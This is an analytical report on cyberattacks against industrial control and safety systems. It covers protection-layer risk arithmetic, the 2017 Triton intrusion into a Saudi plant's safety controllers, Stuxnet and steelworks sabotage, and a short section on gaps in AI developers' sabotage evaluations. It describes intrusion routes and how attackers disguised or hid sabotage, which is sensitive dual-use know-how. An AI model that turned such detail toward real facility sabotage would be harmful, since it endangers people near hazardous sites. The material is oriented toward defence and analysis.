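# Cyberattacks on industrial safety systems as routes to chemical or radiological release

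## How a computer intrusion could cause a toxic or radioactive release

Chemical plants, water works and nuclear sites can hold enough toxic or radioactive material to injure people well beyond the site. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which did not involve a computer intrusion, killed thousands. Since then, companies have put networked computers in control of more of the equipment at such sites, including some used only to shut down dangerous processes. An intruder who reached those computers could, in principle, cause a release without making, buying or moving a weapon. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the plant shut down automatically and no release followed.

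Whether such an intrusion could cause a release depends on the plant's design, particularly on how many separate failures have to happen at once.

### The computers that run a plant and the computers that stop it

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, makes the correction. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds to every few minutes, depending on the process.

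The controller is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. A refinery or chemical works links many controllers to a supervisory layer, where operators monitor the process on screens and adjust set points. Engineers write and change the controllers' programs from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. Together these make up the process control system, which keeps the plant running within its normal limits. Much of this system replaced mechanical or analogue controls. Many companies now connect it to the corporate network so that managers can see production figures, which is one reason an intrusion that begins in an office can reach the controllers.

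Because a process control system can fail, engineers add a safety instrumented system (SIS) for the more serious hazards. The SIS has its own sensors, controller and valves, and it acts only when a reading passes a safety limit, triggering a trip, which is an automatic shutdown to a safe state. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional Safety* (2003), the first edition of IEC 61511, requires that an SIS normally hold the process in the safe state until someone resets it. The standard also calls for a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the SIS's controller.

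IEC 61511 is based on IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general and is meant mainly for device manufacturers. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to the process industries (chemicals, oil refining, gas, paper, non-nuclear power) and is meant for the people who design, integrate and use the systems. The second edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) replaced the 2003 text. Nuclear plants follow separate standards, which are also based on independent layers of protection.

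Both standards matter here mainly because of one rule. A company that does not build its process control system to the safety standard must keep it separate from the SIS, and independent enough that no fault in the control system can stop the SIS from working. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a British industry guide, repeats the standard's reasons. Separation stops one fault from disabling both systems. It lets staff change the control system, which they do far more often than they change the SIS, without disturbing the SIS. It also makes the SIS easier to check and certify, and helps keep intruders out.

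Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. Older plants typically have an air gap, with separate networks and workstations and often separate suppliers. Other plants allow a simple data link between the two controllers. In an integrated design, the controllers remain separate but share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation. In what the 61508 Association calls a common design, the same controller runs both the control and safety functions. The association reported in 2017 that integrated designs were increasingly prevalent and that there were still few common designs, and it warned that cyber risk rises with integration. One reason companies integrate the systems is that operators can then see the SIS's data. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018) pointed out that the standards do not forbid a shared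 network. A plant can therefore comply with IEC 61511 and still have a path that an intruder could use to get from one system to the other.

### How engineers put a number on the danger

The SIS is one of several protection layers. IEC defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Other layers can include the size of a vessel, an alarm that prompts an operator to act, a relief valve that opens when pressure rises too far, a dike that catches a spill, the containment building around a reactor, or an emergency plan for the neighbouring town.

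Engineers rate an SIS by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. This chance is never zero, because an SIS rarely has to act and a fault can go unnoticed until it does. Staff run periodic proof tests to find such faults. The standard sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and assigns a level to each safety function, such as a particular trip, rather than to the whole system.

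| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industries, and the IEC advises designers to avoid needing them, because few organisations could maintain that level of performance over the life of a plant.

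Engineers commonly use layer-of-protection analysis to decide which level a function needs. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, developed the method in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The analyst estimates how often a given upset will occur, multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with a target. If the result is too high, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

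Take an upset that engineers expect 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An operator alarm fails 1 time in 10, an SIS fails 1 time in 100, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of a release is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or one release per million years.

The inputs are invented but plausible. IEC does not let an analyst assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once every eleven years. When such a system serves as a protection layer, the analyst may not credit it with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten, so the example has the alarm fail 1 time in 10. An SIS that fails 1 time in 100 is at the most reliable end of the SIL 1 range.

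The figure of one per million years is for a single chain of events at a single plant, and real hazards have several causes. Chambers analyses a petrol tank that overflows, as one did before the explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005. He considers five causes, all equipment faults or unintentional mistakes, including a stuck gauge and a delivery into the wrong tank. Each cause alone needs at most a SIL 1 trip. Together they give an expected frequency of about 2 in 100,000 years against a target of 1 in 10 million, so the trip must meet SIL 2.

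### What an adversary does to the calculation

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the IEC standard, two failures A and B are dependent if the probability of both, P(A and B), differs from P(A) × P(B). Engineers knew that layers can fail together long before anyone worried about hackers. Under the standard, designers should consider, for instance, whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the sensors of the SIS. In the tank example, the high-level alarm takes its reading from the tank gauge, so Chambers gives the alarm no credit when the gauge sticks. The million-year figure above may need the same correction. If the upset begins with a failure of the control system that runs the alarm, the alarm gives no protection and the expected frequency rises tenfold, to one release per 100,000 years.

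The arithmetic also depends on failures being random. Hardware wears out at unpredictable times but at predictable rates, and the analyst multiplies those rates. IEC distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which have a definite cause, such as an error in a specification or program, and no statistical rate. A deliberate change to a controller's program is more like a systematic failure than a worn part. It takes effect every time the right conditions arise, and an intruder who can alter one controller can often alter its identical backup. NIST warns that in the control systems of pipelines and water networks, redundancy designed to handle faults may not be enough against an attack.

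If an intruder takes over the process control system, deliberately causes the upset and silences the alarm, the upset and the failed alarm become certain, and only the SIS and the relief valve can still prevent a release. If the intruder has also disabled the SIS, only the relief valve is left.

| | Chance failures | Intruder causes the upset and disables the alarm | Intruder also disables the SIS |
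|---|---|---|---|
| Upset | 0.1 per year | certain | certain |
| Alarm fails | 1 in 10 | certain | certain |
| SIS fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | certain |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Release | 1 per million years | 1 in 10,000 per successful attack | 1 in 100 per successful attack |

In this example, keeping the SIS separate accounts for the hundredfold difference between the two attack columns. An intruder who can cross from the control system to the SIS removes that protection.

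The left-hand figure in the bottom row is a rate per year, while the other two are chances per successful attack, so comparing them requires knowing how often such attacks succeed. For the worst case to add no more than one release per million years, successful attacks on that plant would have to happen less than once every 10,000 years. Nobody can estimate such a rate with any confidence. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, cites the "well-known difficulties of characterizing 'attack likelihood'" and looks for a substitute, a safety margin expressed as the difficulty of an attack. The paper acknowledges that the researchers did not yet have a working version.

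Other reductions in estimated frequency in the usual analysis also do not hold for an intrusion. Chambers lowers the frequency of some equipment faults because a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it, about 14 per cent of the year in his example. This is sound for faults that occur at random, but not for an intruder, who can choose to act while the tank is being filled.

Marszal writes in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* that plants' existing hazard reviews consider almost every conceivable process deviation but do not normally cover the deliberate disabling of all safeguards. According to the International Society of Automation, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 introduced a requirement to assess the security of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Kenexis, the consultancy Marszal runs, places the requirement in clause 8.2.4. Marszal co-developed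 one way of meeting it. The reviewer goes back through the existing hazard study and checks, for each scenario, whether an intruder in control of the plant's computers could both bring about the initial cause and defeat every safeguard. The reviewer moves on unless the intruder could do both, in which case the plant must either add a safeguard that no computer can override or hold that part of the control system to a stricter security standard.

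This screen is a sensible way to find the scenarios that most need work, and it reuses a study the plant has already paid for. It does not show that the remaining scenarios are safe. The worked example above would pass the screen because no intruder can switch off the relief valve over a network, yet each successful attack would still have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a release. A plant's managers might well find that too high for a hazard that could kill many people off site.

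### Access, loss of a safety function, and release

News reports, and even technical ones, often fail to distinguish between three outcomes of an attack. An intruder may gain access to OT, meaning they can see or operate some of the control equipment. An attack may cause the loss of a safety function, so that the SIS or another layer would not act if the process needed it. Or an attack may cause a release of hazardous material.

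Access alone harms nobody, though it can lead to stopped production or damaged machines. The loss of a safety function can go unnoticed because a failed trip has no effect until the process needs it. Under the IEC definition of a safety function that acts on demand, its failure creates a hazard only if the process or its control system also fails. A release therefore requires a dangerous upset while the safety function is disabled, and the other layers of protection must fail too.

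An attack on a safety system may leave a plant in a safer state. Chemical Processing reports security specialist Mike Assante's view that the only two reasons to attack a safety instrumented system (SIS) are to force a trip or to prevent one. A forced trip stops production and normally takes the process to its safe state. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, lists loss of safety as the potential impact of the Triton attack and lost production and revenue as the actual impact. The number of intrusions into industrial networks is therefore weak evidence of how likely a release is.

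Some analysts of nuclear plants start with the effects of an attack rather than how it is carried out. *Risks of Cyber Attacks Against DI&C Systems* (2020), a University of Maryland working paper on the digital instruments and controls of nuclear power plants, offers a method for judging how disrupting those systems would affect plant safety. It applies the method to two past attacks and one hypothetical one. This approach lets people discuss effects on a plant openly without publishing a way to attack it.

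In general terms, a release through a computer intrusion requires all of the following:

- The site holds a hazardous material in a quantity and form that could spread and hurt people if it escaped.
- The intruder reaches equipment that can push the process beyond its safe limits, and has enough process knowledge (an engineer's understanding of how that particular plant behaves and fails) to do it.
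- Every layer that would have stopped the upset fails, because the intruder disabled it, because it happened to be faulty, or because nobody designed it for that upset.
- The operators do not notice in time, or cannot shut the process down by hand.
- Whatever remains between the material and the public, such as a dike, a containment building or an evacuation, does not hold back enough of the harm.

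Process knowledge is easy to underrate in this list. An intruder who understands networks but not the plant may set off a trip on the first attempt and alert the operators. The word "certain" in the table above is misleading because it covers work that may take a capable team months and may still fail.

Mechanical and passive protections matter because they need no computer. In a common kind of relief valve, the pressure in the vessel lifts a disc against a spring, and no command over a network can hold the disc down. A dike or a thick concrete building protects simply by being there. Jeffries and colleagues recommend that owners of hazardous processes look for such layers between an intruder's first access and the final consequence, including dikes, relief valves and remote locations for dangerous equipment. They add that safety systems can use relays instead of programmable controllers,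 which lowers the risk of cyberattack. Marszal argues that some safeguard of this type can protect a plant against virtually any conceivable cyberattack. Where no mechanical device fits the hazard, he proposes a simple analogue circuit that duplicates the trip without software.

Mechanical and passive layers make a release much less likely but do not rule it out, and how much they reduce the risk varies from plant to plant. Relief valves can corrode, stick or go uninspected, and each one protects only against the upsets it was sized for. A dike limits how far a spill can spread but does not prevent the spill. A trip does not always end the danger either. IEC notes that some safe states last only as long as the process remains under control. A nuclear reactor is the familiar example, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and must be cooled. The containment building is there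 partly because cooling can fail.

### The question about AI

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they do when a model has them. Their chemical and nuclear assessments mostly test for "uplift", meaning whether a model would help someone obtain, produce or spread a harmful agent for use as a weapon. Facility sabotage, which means causing a release at a site that already holds the material, requires different abilities. A saboteur needs the intrusion skill to reach the control and safety systems, and the process knowledge to understand what an upset would do and which layers of protection would stop it. Tests of weapons knowledge don't measure either ability, and tests of hacking skill measure only the first. A developer could therefore correctly find that a model is of little use for making a chemical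 or nuclear weapon and still not know whether it would help someone cause a toxic or radioactive release.

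## Triton: the 2017 attack on a plant's safety system

In the summer of 2017, intruders put malicious software on the controllers of the safety instrumented system (SIS) at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The security firm FireEye named the software Triton, another security firm, Dragos, called it Trisis, and the US Department of Homeland Security called it HatMan. The software set off emergency shutdowns in June and August, and investigators found it only after the second. According to Jeffries and colleagues, this was the first publicly reported attack to target an SIS.

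The site was probably Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical works on the Red Sea coast, but that identification rests on journalism. E&E News named the plant in a 2019 investigation based partly on non-public documents and anonymous sources, and SecurityWeek and Hart Energy also name it. US prosecutors refer only to a foreign refinery, and Jeffries and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that the victim had never identified itself and that no third party had identified it with confidence. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, founded Petro Rabigh with Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. The complex covers about 3,000 acres and makes more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year.

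The plant used Triconex safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. Some protected the sulphur recovery units and the burners. Refineries remove sulphur from fuel as hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who, according to E&E News's sources, led the first investigation, said the worst case was a release of that gas or an explosion of equipment running at high pressure and temperature.

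### From the office network to the safety controllers

Accounts differ on how the intruders got in. The US Department of the Treasury blamed phishing (deceptive messages to staff) in its 2022 sanctions announcement, *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War*. E&E News blames a badly configured firewall. The US indictment gives no details of the first entry, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* (2022). The starting date is also uncertain. Prosecutors date the campaign from May 2017, but Jeffries and colleagues report that FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant found the intruders had been on the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the SIS.

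The intruders' route after that is clearer. According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, they moved from the office network to a server that stored the plant's historical operating data. There they studied records about the safety controllers. They then used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation in the process control system that was connected to the safety controllers. They installed a backdoor and spent time learning how the workstation and the controllers communicated.

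Several protections should have stopped the attackers. Jeffries and colleagues fault the company for not properly separating the safety network from the rest of the plant's OT. An intruder who started in the office network could reach a workstation that could program the safety controllers, which the rule on separating control and safety systems is meant to prevent.

The last barrier was a physical key switch on each Triconex controller, which an engineer must turn to "program" before anyone can load new code. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) notes that in the normal running position the controller does not permit arbitrary changes to its logic. Staff had left some of the controllers in program mode while the plant was operating, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those. The switch therefore seems to have protected the controllers that had been turned back. Two industry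 analysts writing in Chemical Processing thought the key alone would very likely have prevented the attack. They added that the operators' screens should probably have shown a warning when a controller was in the wrong mode.

### Two shutdowns

The first shutdown came on a Saturday in June 2017, during Ramadan. A Triconex controller tripped part of the complex even though everything else appeared to be working normally. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, but they found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

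Prosecutors now say that the intruders caused this trip by loading an early version of Triton onto a controller in program mode, and that the SIS began an emergency shutdown within minutes. Nobody looked for an intruder at the time. Faulty parts cause unexplained trips far more often than attacks do, and the people who examined the controller were product specialists. Still, analysts who spoke to E&E News considered the visit a missed opportunity, because the group kept its access for another two months.

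It used that time to write a new version for the exact model of controller at the plant. The new version spread from the first controller to others within hours, compromising at least six by E&E News's count. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped and took part of the complex offline. The control room engineers on the weekend shift had seen nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant.

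This time the engineers searched more widely and found unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which should have had little contact. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco that included Gutmanis, who recalled a "state of panic". At first nobody could rule out an employee. The team then found the Triton files, along with other malware of unknown origin. CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* reports that Schneider's technicians at first took Triton for ordinary plant-management software. Jeffries and colleagues explain that the intruders had disguised it as the manufacturer's program for reading SIS logs.

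In mid-August the group realised that the investigators had noticed it, so it deleted traces of its tools from the workstations but stayed in the network. When the company reset passwords and added a second login step by text message, the group, which already controlled parts of the corporate network, arranged to intercept the codes. Aramco's specialists could not remove the intruders, so Petro Rabigh hired FireEye.

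The outage lasted more than a week. Argaam, a Saudi financial news outlet, reported on 14 August that the company had resolved a "brief outage". The restart may have been more dangerous than the shutdown, because the safety controllers protect people only while the process is running and the investigators no longer trusted them. The investigators also worried that the intruders had left behind something that would activate once the intruders lost their connection. WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's "Most Murderous" Malware* (2019), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Gutmanis found it nerve-racking to work at the plant after it restarted.

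### Why the controllers tripped the plant

The technical evidence suggests that the safety controllers acted because they detected an internal fault. No investigator has described a dangerous pressure or temperature that evening, although E&E News opens its account with the safety systems acting to prevent a gas release and an explosion.

Dragos explains that a Triconex controller contains three processor modules, which run the same program and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This design protects against a worn or disturbed component. Like other safety controllers, the Triconex is designed to stop the process rather than let it continue in doubt. Triton had to alter the controller's software while it was running without triggering any of its internal checks, and it failed. Jeffries and colleagues say that a check on the validity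 of the code failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says that several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware, and that the plant then went automatically to a safe state.

The plant escaped partly because it was well designed and partly because the attackers made a programming error. The design meant that the error stopped the process, when it might otherwise have left the process running without protection. This safeguard depended on the malware containing an error. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can do what its makers apparently wanted. If it had worked at Petro Rabigh, the plant would have appeared to run as usual.

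### What the attackers wanted

The US government and several security specialists who studied the case believe the group was preparing to cause physical damage. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) says the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while the plant appeared to operate normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. FireEye wrote in December 2017 that the activity was consistent with a state preparing for an attack. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said at a conference in October 2018 that the attackers meant Triton to be lethal and that neither shutdown was intentional, according to The CyberWire's *TRISIS/TRITON and the rise of malware built to kill* (2018).

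The main argument for this view is that the group had an easier way to stop the plant. Chemical Processing's analysts pointed out that an intruder can do this more easily through the ordinary control system, which the group had reached first. Spending months on a custom tool for the safety controllers makes little sense unless the aim is to prevent a safety shutdown.

The group may instead have wanted a shutdown, a possibility Dragos considered in its first report. A trip that nobody can explain makes operators doubt their safety system, and they may run at reduced output or not at all until they find the cause. That could keep a plant offline for longer than a stop ordered through the control system, and Petro Rabigh lost more than a week to the August trip. Dragos judged that an attack on an SIS was more likely to cause a shutdown than damage, because a shutdown takes much less knowledge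 of the plant. But that judgement, made in December 2017, was about which attacks are feasible, and by the following autumn Lee had concluded that the shutdowns were mistakes. The group's behaviour after June also counts against the idea. It had already caused an unexplained shutdown, but it went on to rewrite the malware for the plant's particular controllers. E&E News's sources believed that the intruders meant to stay hidden in the controllers and wait.

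It is much less certain what they were waiting for. They may not have planned to harm this plant. Some observers suggested to E&E News that Petro Rabigh was a convenient place to practise before attacking more important targets. Others saw a parallel with Russian intrusions into US infrastructure, which American intelligence officials have described as preparation for a possible crisis. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and King Salman visited Moscow that October, which makes a Russian plan to blow up a Saudi refinery that summer harder to explain. Neither E&E News nor the Justice Department describes any attempt to push the process beyond its limits, although the intruders had access to the control system.

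The most useful evidence would be the instructions that the group meant the safety controllers to follow. Triton was mainly a means of delivering them. It gave its operators remote control of a controller and a way to replace its logic. According to Dragos, the replacement logic was in two separate files, which Dragos did not receive. The FBI and Jeffries and colleagues also describe what Triton allowed an attacker to do, but neither describes a program written to cause a particular accident. Somebody may have recovered such a program and kept it secret. Without it, the public evidence can show that the group sought hidden control of the SIS, but not whether it was preparing an attack or holding the capability in reserve.

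According to Dark Reading, prosecutors allege in the indictment that the group had learned how to interfere with the plant's shutdown procedures in a way that would cause catastrophic failure. No court has tested that claim, and Dragos's analysis gives some reason for caution. To turn a disabled SIS into physical damage, an attacker has to know which points in the process have no other safeguard, and Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this purely by spying on a network. It expected the plant's other protection layers to prevent the worst outcome in most cases. The intruders had reached equipment that could disturb a process containing toxic gas, and they came close to disabling the SIS. Lee's description of Triton as built to kill is a reasonable reading of its purpose, but there is no public evidence on whether the intruders knew enough about the process to cause a release, or on whether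 the relief valves and other mechanical protections at Petro Rabigh would have prevented one.

### Attribution to a Russian institute

Iran was the first suspect. It had a motive, and FireEye found signs that a group linked by other firms to the Iranian government had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But that group had little record of breaking into complicated industrial systems, and FireEye's evidence began to point to Moscow.

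FireEye publicly linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow, with high confidence, on 23 October 2018, after a German news outlet had obtained its analysis. The company had traced much of the group's activity to an internet address registered to the institute, and somebody had used that address to read published reports about Triton. One of the group's tools contained an online nickname that also appeared on a Russian social media site. The institute had departments with experience in military technology and critical infrastructure.

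FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton itself, but inferred from the institute's expertise that it could have. FireEye could not rule out that employees had acted without their employer's knowledge, although it thought this less plausible. The institute did not reply to E&E News.

The US government has since made the same accusation with fewer reservations. On 23 October 2020 the Treasury imposed sanctions on TsNIIKhM, and it now states as fact that the institute developed the malware. Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, completely rejected the charges, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2020).

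In June 2021 a federal grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and the Justice Department unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022. It charges him with conspiring to damage an energy facility and attempting to damage one, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. The same day, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the defendants in this case and a related one, or on their accomplices. Britain also sanctioned the institute that day over the attack on the Saudi plant, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* (2022). A week later the US Treasury added Gladkikh, the institute's general director and his deputy to its sanctions list.

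The Justice Department noted in its announcement that an indictment is an allegation. The Treasury did not explain in its 2022 statement how it knew who built the tool, which FireEye could only infer. The case against the institute is still considerably better than a guess, because a private company investigated the intrusion on site and published part of its reasoning, and two governments later reached the same conclusion. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and there is less of it on who ordered the attack than on who carried it out.

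### Later intrusions by the same group

After the August shutdown, according to the FBI, the group broke back into the Saudi company's network and searched a file server for information on how the plant had responded. Prosecutors allege that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the American company that owned them.

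Lee said in 2018 that the group, which Dragos calls Xenotime, had been active since 2014 or 2015 and that there were signs of it in Europe and North America as well as the Middle East. SecurityWeek reports that it later pursued sites with different safety systems in other regions and also targeted electric utilities in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. E&E News reports that by 2019 it was breaking into the suppliers of industrial equipment, often with widely available tools. In March 2022 the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting the global energy sector.

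These later cases involve attempted access, or access to office networks and suppliers. None of the accounts describes the group disabling a second safety system, but they suggest that it kept collecting what it would need to try again, and that its interest extended beyond Schneider's equipment and Saudi Arabia.

### What changed in safety-system practice

Schneider's investigation found that Triton had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the company's controller, although Dragos had initially written that it did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider warned customers in late 2017, released a corrected version in June 2018 and later brought out a controller with stronger security. Replacing safety controllers is slow, however, and the one at the Saudi plant was already ten years old. Nearly four years after the fix, the FBI reported that companies were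 still using older versions that remained vulnerable to a similar attack.

Most of the advice that followed needs no new technology. The FBI recommends that plants put safety controllers on an isolated network, connect the engineering workstation to nothing else, lock the cabinets, keep track of the physical keys and sound an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. If other systems need data from the SIS, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting commands in. Drawing on the events of June 2017, Jeffries and colleagues add that people investigating an unexplained fault in a safety system should consider whether an attack caused it and know whom to call.

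A shared network saves wiring and support costs and lets operators see the SIS's data. Dragos notes that a completely separate network can take that data away from the control system, and that even a less strict barrier means engineers must walk to the safety workstation to change a program. It considered the walk tolerable because such changes should be rare. IEC 61511 allowed control and safety systems to share a network, so the recommendations from Dragos, FireEye and the FBI went further than the standard required. The fact that they were published does not show how many plants followed them.

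Specialists disagreed about how easily others could copy the attack. Researchers at the security firm Nozomi built their own version of Triton in two weeks for a few thousand dollars, and Andrea Carcano, its co-founder, told the 2018 conference that attacks of this kind were no longer only for the elite. Dragos thought Triton would be extremely difficult to use elsewhere, even against the same controllers in another plant, because each SIS is configured for its own process. The two positions are compatible, because Carcano also said that building the whole attack is complex, even though building the malware is not.

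It is unclear whether anyone has successfully attacked another SIS since. In 2019, E&E News described the Petro Rabigh shutdown as the most recent known cyber disruption of a major industrial safety system. The FBI's 2022 warning mentions no second case. Later that year, Jeffries and colleagues listed two related incidents: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid. These accounts confirm no further SIS attack up to 2022, and they don't cover the years from then to 2026. Other attacks may also have gone undetected or undisclosed. At Petro Rabigh, the supplier's specialists examined a controller after the first trip and missed the attack, and five years later the company had still not publicly identified itself as the victim.

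## Attacks that damaged machinery

Triton stopped part of a plant for more than a week but, according to public evidence, damaged no machinery. Intruders damaged machinery in a few other cases: uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, a furnace in Germany, a machine at an Iranian steelworks and refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food plant. Public accounts describe the escape of a potentially hazardous substance, carbon dioxide, only at the food plant. These cases are the best available evidence of how much an intruder must know about a process to damage it.

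### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and two years later *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has acknowledged this.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the lighter and heavier forms of uranium begin to separate. Each machine separates very little, so a plant connects many of them in groups called cascades. The rotors spin close to the limit of their material's strength, so a modest disturbance can shorten their lives or break them.

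The best-known version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors in Iran's centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), based on three years of studying the code, describes another attack that raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges instead. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*, this attack infected the controllers of the Cascade Protection System, which ran the valves and pressure sensors around the centrifuges. The centrifuges were an old and fragile design, and the protection system allowed a cascade to keep running when some of them failed. The attackers used this system to raise the pressure while the operators saw normal readings.

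Unlike the safety system that Triton attacked, the Cascade Protection System protected equipment rather than people. But both groups of attackers targeted the controllers that would otherwise have limited the damage.

Stuxnet's pressure attack came before its attack on the rotors. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, reports Langner's finding that the pressure attack was about ten times as complex as the rotor attack, and stealthier. According to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), nobody would ever have discovered it without the later version. The attackers had left the old code dormant inside the new, and Dark Reading reports that Langner could not explain why. If they had removed it, the public record would lack its most expert example of sabotage, and it may be missing other attacks.

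To build the pressure attack, the attackers needed to know how Iran had arranged its cascades, how the protection system responded to a failing machine and how much pressure a rotor could take. Langner concluded that they must have rehearsed on working centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty ones behave differently. Very few organisations other than governments could do that. Getting the software into the plant was also hard because the plant was not connected to the internet.

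Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. The usual figure of about 1,000 comes from David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. In December 2010 they inferred from international inspectors' counts that Iran had removed and replaced roughly that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010, out of nearly 9,000 installed. The counts don't show why the machines were replaced, and this type of centrifuge often broke without sabotage. Iran admitted only to problems with a limited number of machines. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, argued that the evidence for serious damage was circumstantial and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during that period. Both sides may be partly right, since a plant with enough spares can lose many machines and still increase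 its output. The figure of 1,000 is a plausible estimate of the losses in those months, some of which Stuxnet may not have caused.

Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air to produce corrosive, poisonous hydrogen fluoride, but no public account of Stuxnet describes a leak that hurt anyone. Each centrifuge holds little gas, at below atmospheric pressure, so a cracked machine tends to draw air in. The attackers also seem to have held back. Dark Reading notes that the pressure attack could have caused much more catastrophic damage, and Langner believes that Stuxnet's makers preferred to wear the machines out slowly so that Iran would blame poor engineering. Natanz therefore shows how closely a well-funded team could control physical damage, but it is poor evidence of how hard it would be to cause a release, because the attackers showed no sign of wanting one.

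### Two steelworks

In December 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, disclosed that attackers had damaged a steelworks, which it did not name. The attackers deceived staff with targeted emails and worked their way into the production systems. Control components failed, and a furnace could not be shut down in the regular way, according to the English wording quoted in *Damage to German Factory Shows Danger of ICS Hacks* (Lemos, 2014). The BSI called the damage "massive". PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* notes that no injuries were reported.

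Almost everything else is uncertain. PBS calls the equipment a blast furnace, but SANS ICS (2014), the industrial branch of an American security training organisation, found that the translated report did not specify the type, so its analysts could not work out what sort of damage mishandling the process might have caused. The German government never disclosed the extent of the damage, according to De Tomas Colatin's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, an entry in an online handbook of cyber law.

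Trend Micro's *German Steel Plant Suffers Significant Damage from Targeted Attack* credits the attackers with knowledge of both IT security and industrial control processes. That may be correct, but the published facts would also fit intruders who disrupted controllers they did not understand and wrecked the furnace by accident. A furnace full of molten metal needs continuous control, so losing that control is dangerous in itself. The case shows that an intrusion can do heavy damage at a steelworks, but not how much the intruders had to know.

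There is more evidence about the attack on Khouzestan Steel, a state-owned Iranian company, on 27 June 2022, but the accounts conflict. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked Khouzestan and two other steelmakers, and published a video, apparently from a security camera. BBC's *Predatory Sparrow* says the video shows workers leaving part of the plant before a machine begins to spew molten steel, and people then pouring water on the fire with hoses. *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, found no reports of significant damage at the other two firms.

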